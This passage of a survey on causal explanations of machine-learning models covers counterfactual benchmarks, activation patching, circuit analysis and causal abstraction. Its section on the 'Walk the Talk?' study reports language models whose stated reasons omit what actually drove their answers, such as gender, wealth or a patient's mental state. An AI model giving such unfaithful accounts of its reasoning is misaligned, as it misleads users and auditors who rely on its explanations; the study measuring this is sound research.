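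*OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) removes objects from real photographs, which avoids generating whole scenes. A language model that accepts images lists the concepts in a photograph, a second model outlines each one, and a third removes it and fills the gap with plausible background. The concept's score is the resulting fall in the classifier's confidence. The method works with any classifier that returns scores and needs no fixed list of concepts.

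But an outline can contain more than one concept. For one class of parrot, removing "macaw" or "plumage" greatly reduced confidence, while removing "beak" or "eye" had little effect. Erasing a macaw also erases its beak, eyes and colours, so the comparison partly reflects how much of the image disappeared. Removing one object at a time can also miss the effects of two objects when either alone is enough for the class, as with the rain and the sprinkler. Properties such as lighting or age have no outline, so they cannot be removed this way.

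Texts are easier to edit than images. A person can change a review from praising the food to criticising it and keep the rest natural, but this is slow and expensive, and each editor decides which other sentences have to change. A language model can make such edits cheaply, but what else it changes depends on the associations it learned from its training data.

Both kinds of editor also have to choose between measuring the direct and the total effect. If they change the gender in a job application from male to female, they can measure the direct effect by leaving the applicant's education and work experience alone, or the total effect by changing these to what they might have been had the applicant been a woman.

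### Tests with edited and generated texts

In 2022, Eldar David Abraham and colleagues released CEBaB, the first dataset for testing concept-based explanations of text classifiers against controlled changes to the text. It contains short restaurant reviews labelled for four concepts. People rewrote reviews to change one concept at a time, and the difference between a classifier's outputs for the two versions was treated as the concept's true effect on that review. Many popular explanation methods estimated these effects no better than a naive baseline that looked up another review with the desired concept value.

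A year later, Yair Gat and colleagues found that using a language model to rewrite text gave the best explanations on CEBaB, ahead of methods that look for a similar existing text. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, question what that result measured, because CEBaB's human edits were only guesses at what a different review would have looked like, and a language model could do well by editing the way people do.

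#### Texts from a known causal model

Toker and colleagues instead wrote the causal model first and generated the texts from it. In one of their three datasets, a nurse talks to someone from human resources, and a model predicts whether the nurse will experience violence at work. One equation assigns the nurse's department:

```
department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise, rounded to 0, 1, 2 or 3
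```

Gender is 1 for men and 0 for women, and race is 0 for African American nurses. Department 1 is intensive care and department 2 is psychiatry. With noise of 0.8, an African American man has a department value of 1.7, which rounds to 2 (psychiatry). If the same nurse had been a woman, the value would have been 1.2, which rounds to 1 (intensive care). The counterfactual interview must therefore change both the gender and the department, as it does in one of the published examples.

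The language model GPT-4o writes a text from each set of concept values, using a persona with personal details and a template based on real documents or typical interview questions. Following Pearl's three steps, the counterfactual keeps the same persona, template and all the noise terms. GPT-4o runs without randomness because it might otherwise write a completely different story the second time.

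| Dataset | Type of text | What the model predicts | Pairs of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No violence, verbal violence or physical violence | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | The writer's disease | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | The applicant's quality | 998 |

The texts average more than 300 words, and each causal graph has at least eight concepts. In the medical data, the disease causes the symptoms. In the CV data, gender affects the applicant's quality only through concepts such as education and work experience. Thirteen annotators checked a sample and found 94 percent of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 85 percent in the CV data.

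The equations are unrealistically simple. For example, they assign nurses to departments by rounding a sum. Toker and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for their purpose, because the benchmark tests whether an explanation describes the classifier correctly, not whether the classifier's inputs are realistic.

#### The ranking of methods

They tested the explanation methods on five models. Three had been fine-tuned on the generated texts, and the other two, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, had not. The table gives two averages for each method. The error is the distance between the estimated and true effects, so lower is better. The order score is how often the method correctly ranked two changes by their effect on a class's probability.

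| Method | Error | Order score |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, with a network fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on exact concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, with a network not trained on the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the model's internal activity | 0.65 | 0.46 |

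Matching means finding existing texts that have the desired concept value and otherwise resemble the original. The erasure result covers only the three fine-tuned models on the medical data. Rewriting by a language model was the best method on CEBaB but almost the worst here, with an order score of 0.49, about what random guessing would achieve.

Toker and colleagues attribute this to the rewriting model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which edits according to its own assumptions, without access to the equations. Matched texts come from the same causal model as the originals, so their other concepts vary as that model specifies. This advantage mattered less on CEBaB, where the texts used as the standard of comparison were also edits.

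Their test of different instructions complicates this explanation. On the CV data, they told Gemini either to keep every other concept fixed or to let the mediators, which the prompt named, change. If failing to update the mediators were the main problem, the second instruction should have worked better, but its order score was 0.54, compared with 0.58 for the first. They nevertheless describe the second instruction as the best and used it in the main comparison. Rewriting might therefore have scored slightly higher there with the first instruction, though probably not enough to overtake matching. Gemini may also have failed for other reasons, such as a difference in style between its edits and texts written entirely by GPT-4o.

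The winning method also had an advantage because it measures similarity with a fine-tuned DeBERTa network, and one of the five models tested was a fine-tuned DeBERTa too. The method's error was 0.16 for that model and 0.48 for GPT-4o, where it was only slightly ahead of the other matching methods.

#### How much the models respond to gender and race

The same pairs of texts show how strongly each model responds to a concept. In the workplace data, the true effect of gender is 1.27 on the researchers' scale. Its effect was 1.31 on the fine-tuned Qwen-2.5, 0.59 on GPT-4o and 0.23 on Llama-3.1. Toker and colleagues suggest that safety training has made GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 less sensitive to demographic traits.

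Safety training may be part of the reason, but GPT-4o's response to race in the same data was 0.72, well above the true effect of 0.48. Both models also responded less than the fine-tuned ones to symptoms such as headache and weakness, and there is no obvious reason why safety training would suppress those responses. Neither model had been trained on these datasets, so they could not have learned the effects in the equations.

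### Comparing stated reasons with actual effects

Language models can also explain their own answers in words, and researchers can check those explanations with counterfactual texts. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74 percent of 100 trials, citing age, skills and character. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, in 70 percent of trials, but none of its explanations mentioned gender.

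To measure such mismatches, the researchers calculate two numbers for every concept in a question:

- the actual effect, which is how far the distribution of the model's answers moves when the concept changes;
- the stated effect, which is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as a reason.

The faithfulness score is the correlation between the stated and actual effects across concepts. It is 1 if the stated effects rise exactly in line with the actual ones, and negative if the explanations tend to cite the concepts that matter least.

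GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question, rewrote the question with a concept changed or removed, and judged which concepts an explanation cited. The model under test answered each version 50 times. Because this is expensive, the study used only 30 questions per dataset and a statistical model that assumes similar concepts have effects of similar size.

One set of questions, adapted from 2023 work by Miles Turpin and colleagues, was designed to elicit social stereotypes from models. GPT-3.5 had the highest faithfulness score, 0.75, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 0.62 and GPT-4o with 0.56. The 90 percent intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be due to chance.

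In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements, the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered that the question could not be determined. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o often chose the man asking for help. Wealth therefore had a large effect on their answers, but their explanations cited the ambiguity of the question and almost never mentioned wealth. Matton and colleagues infer that safety training led the models to avoid judgements when a question mentions a social group.

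GPT-3.5 also showed the kind of bias that such training is meant to prevent. It was more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help when he was rich as when he was poor, again without citing wealth. It still had the highest faithfulness score of the three models on this question, because it correctly cited the men's tasks, which had an even larger effect. A model can therefore get a high score despite an omission that an auditor would consider serious.

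The scores were lower on questions from medical licensing exams, at 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One question describes a 19-year-old who collapses at cheerleading practice and refuses food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but none of its explanations mentioned it. All of them mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

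The method can miss the influence of concepts that carry the same information. If two symptoms point to the same diagnosis, removing either one alone may leave the answer unchanged, and an explanation that cites them will then look unfaithful. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that correlated concepts can cause errors and suggest changing several at once. Much newer models have since replaced the three they tested, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

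### Training a network to use its concepts

A concept bottleneck model's explanations can also be misleading. The model might correctly label a cardinal's plumage as red while its prediction depends on the crest. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this during training.

CCW-Net (Causal Concept Wrapper Network) converts an existing model's internal activity into one vector per concept. The vector's length shows whether the concept is present, and its direction can show what form it takes, such as how sharp a turn is. A final layer calculates the output from these vectors alone, so the concepts are the only mediators between input and output, and the input has no direct effect to account for. A vector of length zero adds nothing to the output.

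Besides accuracy, training rewards four properties:

- **Necessity:** replacing an absent concept's vector with one for a present concept should not change the output.
- **Sufficiency:** the separate contributions of the concepts that are present should add up to the correct output.
- **Independence:** the contributions of all the concepts should add up to the total change in output, with no interactions.
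- **Presence:** each concept that is present should contribute at least an equal share.

The replacement vectors in the first condition come from a separate generative model, which learns what a concept's vector looks like when its label is reversed.

To test the result, the researchers compare pairs of similar situations that differ in one concept, such as whether an aircraft is climbing or diving. They swap the concept vectors between the two one at a time and measure how much each swap changes the output. This is an interventional version of the natural indirect effect. The table shows the percentage of the effect that passes through concepts labelled as present, which should be close to 100. For the birds, they use a simpler test, setting each concept to absent in turn.

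| Task | CCW-Net | Same network without the causal training | Earlier concept network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another aircraft | 94.5 | 88.1 | 50.0 |
| Driving a simulated racing car | 89.8 | 87.5 | 33.1 |
| Identifying bird species | not tested | 91.3 | 41.6 |

In the aircraft task, two of the four concepts are present at any time, so an even spread over all four would put 50 percent on the present ones. The earlier network identified those concepts with at least 91 percent accuracy, but its output didn't depend on them any more than on the absent ones. A model's accuracy in identifying concepts is therefore poor evidence that it uses them.

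Most of the improvement comes from the network's design. In the racing task, the causal training added only 2.3 points, less than the uncertainty in either figure. The training made little difference when each concept had a single number, but with a vector of 16 numbers per concept, it added 8 points for the aircraft and 12 for the car in separate tests.

The necessity condition may explain why. It requires that switching on an absent concept has no effect, while sufficiency requires the same concept to drive the output when it is present. A vector can meet both conditions by pointing in different directions in different situations, which a single number can hardly do. The necessity condition also makes the network unreliable for some counterfactuals. If "dive" is absent, a perfectly trained network would not respond to switching it on, so the experiment would not show what a dive command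 does.

Wrong labels harmed the training much more than missing ones. In the aircraft task, labelling only 10 percent of the data reduced the share passing through present concepts from 97.3 to 93.3 percent, a drop within the variation between training runs. Making 10 percent of the labels wrong reduced it to 71.6 percent, although the network still identified the concepts almost as accurately as before.

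All these effects describe how the wrapper's output depends on its own concept vectors, not how the original model reached its decisions. In the racing task, the wrapper's error in predicting the correct steering, throttle and brake was 0.042, compared with 0.0015 for the earlier concept network, although both could complete the track. The explanations would apply to a real aircraft or car only if the wrapper steered it in place of the original model.

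## Parts of a neural network as mediators

Instead of adding a wrapper like CCW-Net, researchers can intervene on a model's own internal parts to learn how it reaches an answer. A neural network calculates its output in layers, and the numbers that each layer passes on are its activations. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as a structural causal model:

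```
H1 = f1(X)     activations of the first layer
H2 = f2(H1)    activations of the second layer
Y  = f3(H2)    output
```

Only the input X comes from outside. The equations have no noise terms, so the same input always produces the same activations and output.

A researcher with a copy of the network knows every equation in this graph and can record every variable or set it to any value. Hidden confounding is therefore no longer the main obstacle. The input is a common cause of all the activations, but the researcher chooses it. Natural direct and indirect effects are defined by mixed situations that nobody can observe in a patient. In a network, the researcher can create such a situation with one extra run, in which the network processes one input while one of its parts is set to the activations it would have on another.

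The remaining difficulties are that a network has many parts, the parts are unlabeled, and the effect of one part depends on the others. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithms networks have learned. They often treat a component as a mediator and ask how much of the input's effect on the output passes through it.

### Activation patching

The standard tool is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose a language model has to continue "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", an example from Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The right answer is "Juana". Patching then takes four steps:

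1. Choose two inputs. The clean prompt is the sentence above. The corrupted prompt has the same wording but three unrelated names, so nothing shows who gets the mango.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the activation of one component.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, but replace that component's activation with the stored one. All later components recalculate.
4. Compare the output with that of an ordinary run on the corrupted prompt.

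In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the component is often an attention head, which moves information from earlier words to later ones. The output is usually the difference between two logits, the scores a model gives to possible next words before converting them to probabilities. Here it is the logit of "Juana" minus the logit of "Kristi".

The change in output is the natural indirect effect of the prompt through that component, because the rest of the model still receives the corrupted prompt. Asiaee gives a version on a scale from 0 to 1:

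```
recovery = (patched output − corrupted output) / (clean output − corrupted output)
```

If the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, 0 on the corrupted one and 1 after the patch, the component recovers a quarter of the behaviour. Asiaee cuts off fractions below 0 and above 1, which simplifies the statistics but hides components that push towards the wrong answer.

The result is exact for one pair of prompts, but uncertain when researchers generalise it to other prompts. By a standard formula that Asiaee uses, 738 random pairs are enough to estimate average recovery to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. This holds only if the researcher fixes the number of pairs in advance. A researcher who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good needs a wider margin of error.

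### The study of gender bias

Jesse Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models in a 2020 study of gender bias in OpenAI's GPT-2. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains the measure of bias with the prompt "The technician told the customer that she". If the next words are "had completed the repair", the woman is the technician, whereas "could pay with cash" makes her the customer, which fits the stereotype.

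```
ratio  = P("had completed the repair") / P("could pay with cash")
effect = ratio after patching / ratio before patching − 1
```

A ratio below 1 means that the model favours the stereotype. The second prompt replaces "she" with "he", and the researcher copies a head's activation from the "he" run into the "she" run. The effect is the proportional increase in the ratio, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 is an effect of 0.2.

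Yan and colleagues used this measure on the same family of models. They first patched each head separately, then patched the 10 percent of heads with the largest effects together. On WinoBias, a set of prompts about occupations, the ratio rose by 11 percent in the small version of GPT-2 and by 52 percent in the largest. Patching four times as many heads gave increases of 11 and 54 percent, so a small share of the heads accounted for most of the effect that this method could find.

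Vig and colleagues assumed that a head's effect does not interact with the rest of the model. They had some evidence for this, since patching from "he" to "she" and from "she" to "he" gave similar results for the heads they studied.

### Why the two directions can disagree

Researchers can restore a clean activation in a corrupted run, which they call denoising, or put a corrupted activation into a clean run, which they call noising. Noising is now the usual way to measure a component's importance. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two procedures measure different quantities. In Y(p, q), let p be the prompt that the rest of the model receives and q the prompt that supplies the component's activation:

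```
denoising effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)
noising effect   = Y(clean, clean)     − Y(clean, corrupted)

interaction      = noising effect − denoising effect
                 = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)
                   − Y(corrupted, clean) + Y(corrupted, corrupted)
```

The interaction is the same remainder that made education's direct and indirect effects add up to less than the total effect. Denoising leaves it out, while noising includes it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use "natural indirect effect" only for the noising version, but Pearl's original definition, applied to the change from the corrupted to the clean prompt, matches denoising.

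Transformers make such interactions hard to avoid. Each component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers read. Patching changes one contribution to the total and leaves the others alone. Because the later layers are not linear, the effect of the changed contribution depends on the rest of the total. The paper derives an exact expression:

```
interaction = (change in the component) × (average curvature) × (change in everything else)
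```

The changes are vectors of differences between the two prompts, and the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives of the output. If the later layers were linear in the relevant range, the curvature would be zero and the two procedures would agree. The procedures also nearly agree when the prompts are so similar that the activations barely change.

Experiments on GPT-2 small support this. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, noising and denoising gave almost identical rankings of the attention heads, with a correlation of 0.996. In the task of naming the recipient, the correlation was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.51 when it used three new ones. With three new names, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was only 0.15.

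Vaidyanathan and colleagues say Vig's group found so little interaction because the prompts were similar. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own correlation for gender-bias prompts was only 0.60.

Tests on artificial networks can understate the problem. Researchers compiled 129 small transformers from known programs to test interpretability methods, and 99 of them had practically no interaction for any component.

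### The circuit for indirect objects

The task of naming the recipient is called "indirect object identification". In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit for it in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour, and this one contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Early heads detect that a name occurs twice. S-inhibition heads pass this information on, and name movers then copy the other name to the output. Two negative name movers push the output towards the wrong name.

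The table shows average effects on the logit difference over 1,000 pairs of prompts, from Vaidyanathan and colleagues. The corrupted prompts used new names.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Name mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Detecting the repeated name | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
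| Layer 8, head 6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | 0.37 |

A name mover's stored activation already contains the right name, so restoring it has a large effect even when the rest of the model has the corrupted prompt. Damaging the same head in a clean run does little harm, or even helps. A clean run does depend on the detecting head's signal, but restoring that signal alone in a corrupted run achieves nothing, because the corrupted prompt doesn't contain the right name for later heads to copy.

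Keeping only the 26 highest-scoring heads would therefore lose different parts of the circuit with each procedure. Noising would lose the second name mover, which it ranks 142nd out of 144 heads and denoising ranks second. Denoising would lose eight of the nine heads that detect the repeated name, all of which noising keeps.

The choice of corrupted prompt also matters. If it only swaps the two names, one name still occurs twice, so the outputs of the heads that detect repetition change little. Noising would then miss all four heads of the type in the table's third row, including the one listed there, which noising ranks second when the corrupted prompt uses new names. An effect measured by patching is always relative to a pair of prompts, just as an applicant's Shapley values are relative to a baseline.

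### Backup components

Some components have small effects because other components compensate when these fail. Thomas McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect in 2023, after the mythical monster that grew new heads whenever one was cut off.

Two early MLP blocks in GPT-2 partly compensate for each other when the model must complete a range of years, such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17", with a later year. MLP blocks are, along with attention, the main components of a transformer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed each block's contribution by replacing its output with averages from other prompts. Removing the first block lowered the score by 0.37, and removing the second lowered it by 0.52. Removing both lowered it by 1.11, about 0.22 more than the sum of the separate drops.

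For a larger set, the joint effect is the sum of the individual noising effects plus an interaction for every group of two or more components. A circuit of 26 heads has more than 67 million such groups. Together, these interactions can be large enough that corrupting more heads does less harm. Corrupting the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. The heads outside the circuit raised the logit difference by 1.4 when the circuit was intact and lowered it by 1.1 when the circuit was corrupted.

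The interaction in a single head's score does not show which heads are backups. Wang's group had labelled eight heads as backups, four of which behaved much like name movers. All four had negative interactions, as one might expect of a backup, but three of them had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. Another of the eight had an interaction close to zero, yet its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were disabled, and one went from harmful to helpful (−0.36 to 0.24). Finding these relationships required removing groups of heads together.

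#### Holding the backups still

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) borrows a remedy from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so a simple counterfactual test doesn't count her throw as a cause. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break. Urbaniak and colleagues used the same method for Alice's rejected loan.

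In a network, the researcher patches one group of attention heads and holds some later heads at their pre-patch values, so that the later heads can't compensate. With ordinary noising, the name movers in GPT-2's circuit had an effect of 0.14 and the backup heads 0.74. When the effects were averaged over different choices of heads to hold fixed, the name movers had an effect of 1.16 and the backup heads 0.60.

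Because it isn't possible to test every group, the paper introduces JuntaLearner, which learns which groups are worth testing. The method gives each head a score that affects how likely it is to select that head. It repeatedly selects groups, patches them, and raises the scores of heads in groups whose patching does more damage. It starts with large groups, which can include a head and its backups, then moves to smaller ones to separate their members.

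The researchers ranked the attention heads of three language models on five tasks and judged the rankings on three measures, each with a maximum of 1. "Removal" is how much of the behaviour disappears when the top-ranked heads are patched. "Recovery" is how much remains when everything else is patched. "Specificity" is removal minus the average damage to other tasks. All three give extra weight to small circuits.

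| Method | Removal | Recovery | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each case and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Noising one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner hardly improves on testing heads one at a time. The top row makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers chose the settings using the same scores that the table reports. Holding later heads fixed lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B and improved only specificity on Qwen3-1.7B, so it does not explain the gains. Training on groups that shrink over time helped on every model. The method's clearest advantage is speed on large models. On Llama, its slowest task took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for testing every head.

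#### Searching for the most influential set

Yan and colleagues search directly for the set of components that changes a chosen measure most. They let each component be partly patched, with a weight m between 0 (its own activation) and 1 (the activation from the other prompt). Because the weights vary continuously, ordinary training methods can optimise them, which replaces a search through separate sets. A penalty on the total weight keeps the set small, and another, proportional to m(1 − m), pushes each weight towards 0 or 1.

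On gender-bias prompts in GPT-2 medium, a set with 40 percent of the attention heads raised the ratio by 23.3 percent. Combining the individually strongest heads raised it by 20.5 percent. Repeatedly adding the best remaining head raised it by 23.7 percent, but took almost six hours instead of a minute and a half.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the effect of combining the strongest individual heads fell from 45 to 37 percent as the set grew from 10 to 40 percent of the heads. The heads interfered with each other in ways that could not be seen from their separate scores. The new method raised the ratio by 245 percent when it used 40 percent of the heads. This is an impressive search result, but it is harder to interpret as a finding about bias, because a higher ratio counts as better even after the model favours the opposite stereotype.

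### Matching a network to a simpler causal model

Causal abstraction is used to explain what a network's influential components calculate, in addition to identifying them. It compares the network with a simpler causal model, an algorithm whose intermediate variables have a clear meaning. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern gave a general definition in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks.

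One of Sutter and colleagues' test tasks has four inputs. The answer is "yes" if the first pair and the second pair are both equal or both unequal. A natural algorithm first calculates whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results. To test whether a network works this way, the researcher picks the activations that might represent "the first pair is equal" and performs an interchange intervention:

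1. Run the network on a base input in which both pairs are equal. The answer is "yes".
2. Run it on a source input in which the first pair is unequal, and store the chosen activations.
3. Run the base input again with the stored activations in place.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. The first pair now counts as unequal and the second as equal, so the algorithm's answer is "no".

If the network also answers "no", it passes this test. The share of such tests that a network passes is its interchange intervention accuracy.

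#### Many explanations for one network

More than one explanation can pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for the researchers to list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and calculated XOR. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second.

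A search that started from the network found 85 parts that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 ways to interpret each part's neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. A search that started from two candidate algorithms found 159 ways to match them to the network's activations with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

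Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2 percent of networks had exactly one match to an algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

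XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a small amount of added noise, so it offers little evidence for choosing between explanations. Méloux and colleagues also tested a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced its output, so if the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. They do not claim to have shown the same for large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear there should explain why.

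#### When any algorithm fits

A network may spread one variable over many neurons. Researchers therefore usually apply a reversible transformation to the activations, called an alignment map, before they swap anything. In most studies the map is linear, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter and colleagues prove that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it, under five conditions:

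- the possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- in every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network gives the correct answers.

The second and third conditions explain why the match is uninformative. If the activations still identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and return an activation that produces that output. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are realistic for language models, though the third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies.

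In practice, a map also has to be learned from examples. On the task with two pairs, linear maps matched the natural algorithm well in the early layers but less well in the third, which might suggest that the network represents the two equalities early on. This pattern disappeared with non-linear maps, which gave a nearly perfect match in every layer. The most complicated maps reached over 80 percent accuracy even on networks with random weights.

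The researchers then tested the Pythia language models on identifying indirect objects. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps achieved perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size, even though these models could not do the task at all. The theorem does not cover these cases because they violate its last condition. In the task with two pairs, however, accuracy never got much above 50 percent for one algorithm, a version that merely copies the first input. The researchers suspect that their maps were too small.

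The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task, while complicated maps were almost perfectly accurate from the start. They find this suggestive but can't justify it formally. There is also evidence that some networks represent some information non-linearly, which linear maps would miss.

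A better safeguard is to test the map on new material. When the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences, the non-linear maps failed. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn one that generalises. Success on unfamiliar names is therefore much stronger evidence for an explanation than a high score on familiar ones, though Méloux's results suggest that several explanations could still pass this test.

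Others doubt that an explanation has to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued similarly after Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can activate pathways that a network does not normally use. They replied that the resulting explanation could still predict and control the network's behaviour. That is a good defence if the goal is to steer a model, but not if it is to learn how the model works when nobody intervenes. According to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult.

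### Assumptions that papers leave out

Every method in this field relies on assumptions that its scores do not test. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists three for activation patching: the chosen components include every causal pathway, patching does not activate normally dormant pathways, and the output measure captures the behaviour of interest.

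They examined ten well-known papers to see whether researchers state such assumptions. None of the papers had a section on them, six discussed them in part, and four didn't mention them. No paper ran a test that could have falsified an assumption, although three checked how sensitive their results were. Five treated a score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's output, as support for a causal claim without stating what else the claim required. Three more also treated a score as support but added caveats. The other two kept the score separate from the assumptions, and both were critiques of existing methods.

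The authors chose the ten papers themselves and only one person classified them, so the counts do not show how common the problem is. In a second audit, two people classified 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. They again found no section on assumptions, but an abstract would rarely reveal whether a paper has one, so this adds little to the first result. They judged that between 19 and 26 papers used a score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how disagreements were settled. They agreed only modestly on whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

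Lin and Liu want papers that make causal claims to give a numbered list of their assumptions, test at least one and explain what would follow if it failed. For GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, the first assumption would be that the 26 heads include every pathway. The other 118 heads were later found to contribute 1.4 to the logit difference, which is evidence against that assumption.

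## Where the graph comes from and what a wrong graph does

A researcher can read the graph connecting a neural network's parts from its code, but nobody can look up the graph connecting a borrower's education to their income. The choice of graph can change explanations a great deal.

In the lender's records, which omit regional prosperity, income rises by 1 for each unit of education, and education rises by about 0.57 for each unit of income. If all the noise is normally distributed, at least three graphs reproduce these records exactly. The table shows what each graph implies for the loan score and for the applicant with E = 1 and I = 2.

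| Assumed graph | Rise in average score if everyone gets one more unit of education | Education the applicant needs to reach 7 | Causal Shapley values (education, income) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education → income, with prosperity as a hidden common cause | 2 | 2 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| Education → income only | 3 | 1.67 | 2, 3 |
| Income → education only | 1 | 3 | 0.43, 4.57 |

The top row is correct, because the example started from that graph. An analyst who used the middle row would mistake the whole association between education and income for an effect of education. In the bottom row, more education leaves income unchanged, so education affects the score only directly. Changing the education entry on the form raises the score by 1 whichever graph is right. The graph matters only for explanations that involve the applicant's real education.

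### The causal hierarchy theorem

More records would not help the lender choose. The causal hierarchy theorem, proved by Bareinboim and colleagues, shows that this is normal. It concerns three levels of causal questions: seeing, doing and imagining otherwise. For almost any structural causal model, another model gives the same answers to every question at one level but a different answer to some question at a higher level. "Almost any" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

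Observational data alone never settle every question about interventions. Whenever some variables are associated, one can construct a rival model in which a single hidden variable drives all of them and none influences another. In the loan example, such a model would reproduce the records perfectly, yet education would have no effect on income. Experiments can settle every counterfactual, but only in rare cases, such as when X is a coin flip and Y copies X. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, proved a related result using a different notion of rarity, in which the models that allow substantive causal inference without assumptions form a "meager" set.

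The theorem rules out any general procedure that takes only records, however many, and returns the effects of interventions. It still allows causes to be inferred from records combined with assumptions, as Bareinboim's group emphasises, and a causal graph is one way to state those assumptions. A method that reports the effects of real features without requiring a graph must therefore make causal assumptions in some other way.

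### Experts, time order and independence tests

A graph most often comes from an expert in the subject, who doesn't have to draw every arrow. It may be enough to say that certain features can't influence one another, or to sort the features into groups by causal order, as Heskes and colleagues did for the bicycle data.

Time order is usually the least controversial kind of knowledge. If an applicant finished school ten years ago, this year's income can't have affected their schooling, which rules out the bottom row of the table. But time order can't distinguish the other two graphs, because a hidden common cause could have acted before both schooling and income.

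Language models can also propose or check arrows. Reddy and colleagues used GPT-3.5 this way for their graph of fuel economy. Such answers are best treated as easily obtained expert opinion. They are based on what people have written about the variables, so they are likely to omit a common cause that experts have overlooked.

Other methods learn part of the graph from the records. The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, works as follows:

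1. Connect every pair of variables with a line.
2. Remove the line between two variables if they are independent, either on their own or among cases with the same values of some other variables. Test small sets of other variables first, then larger ones.
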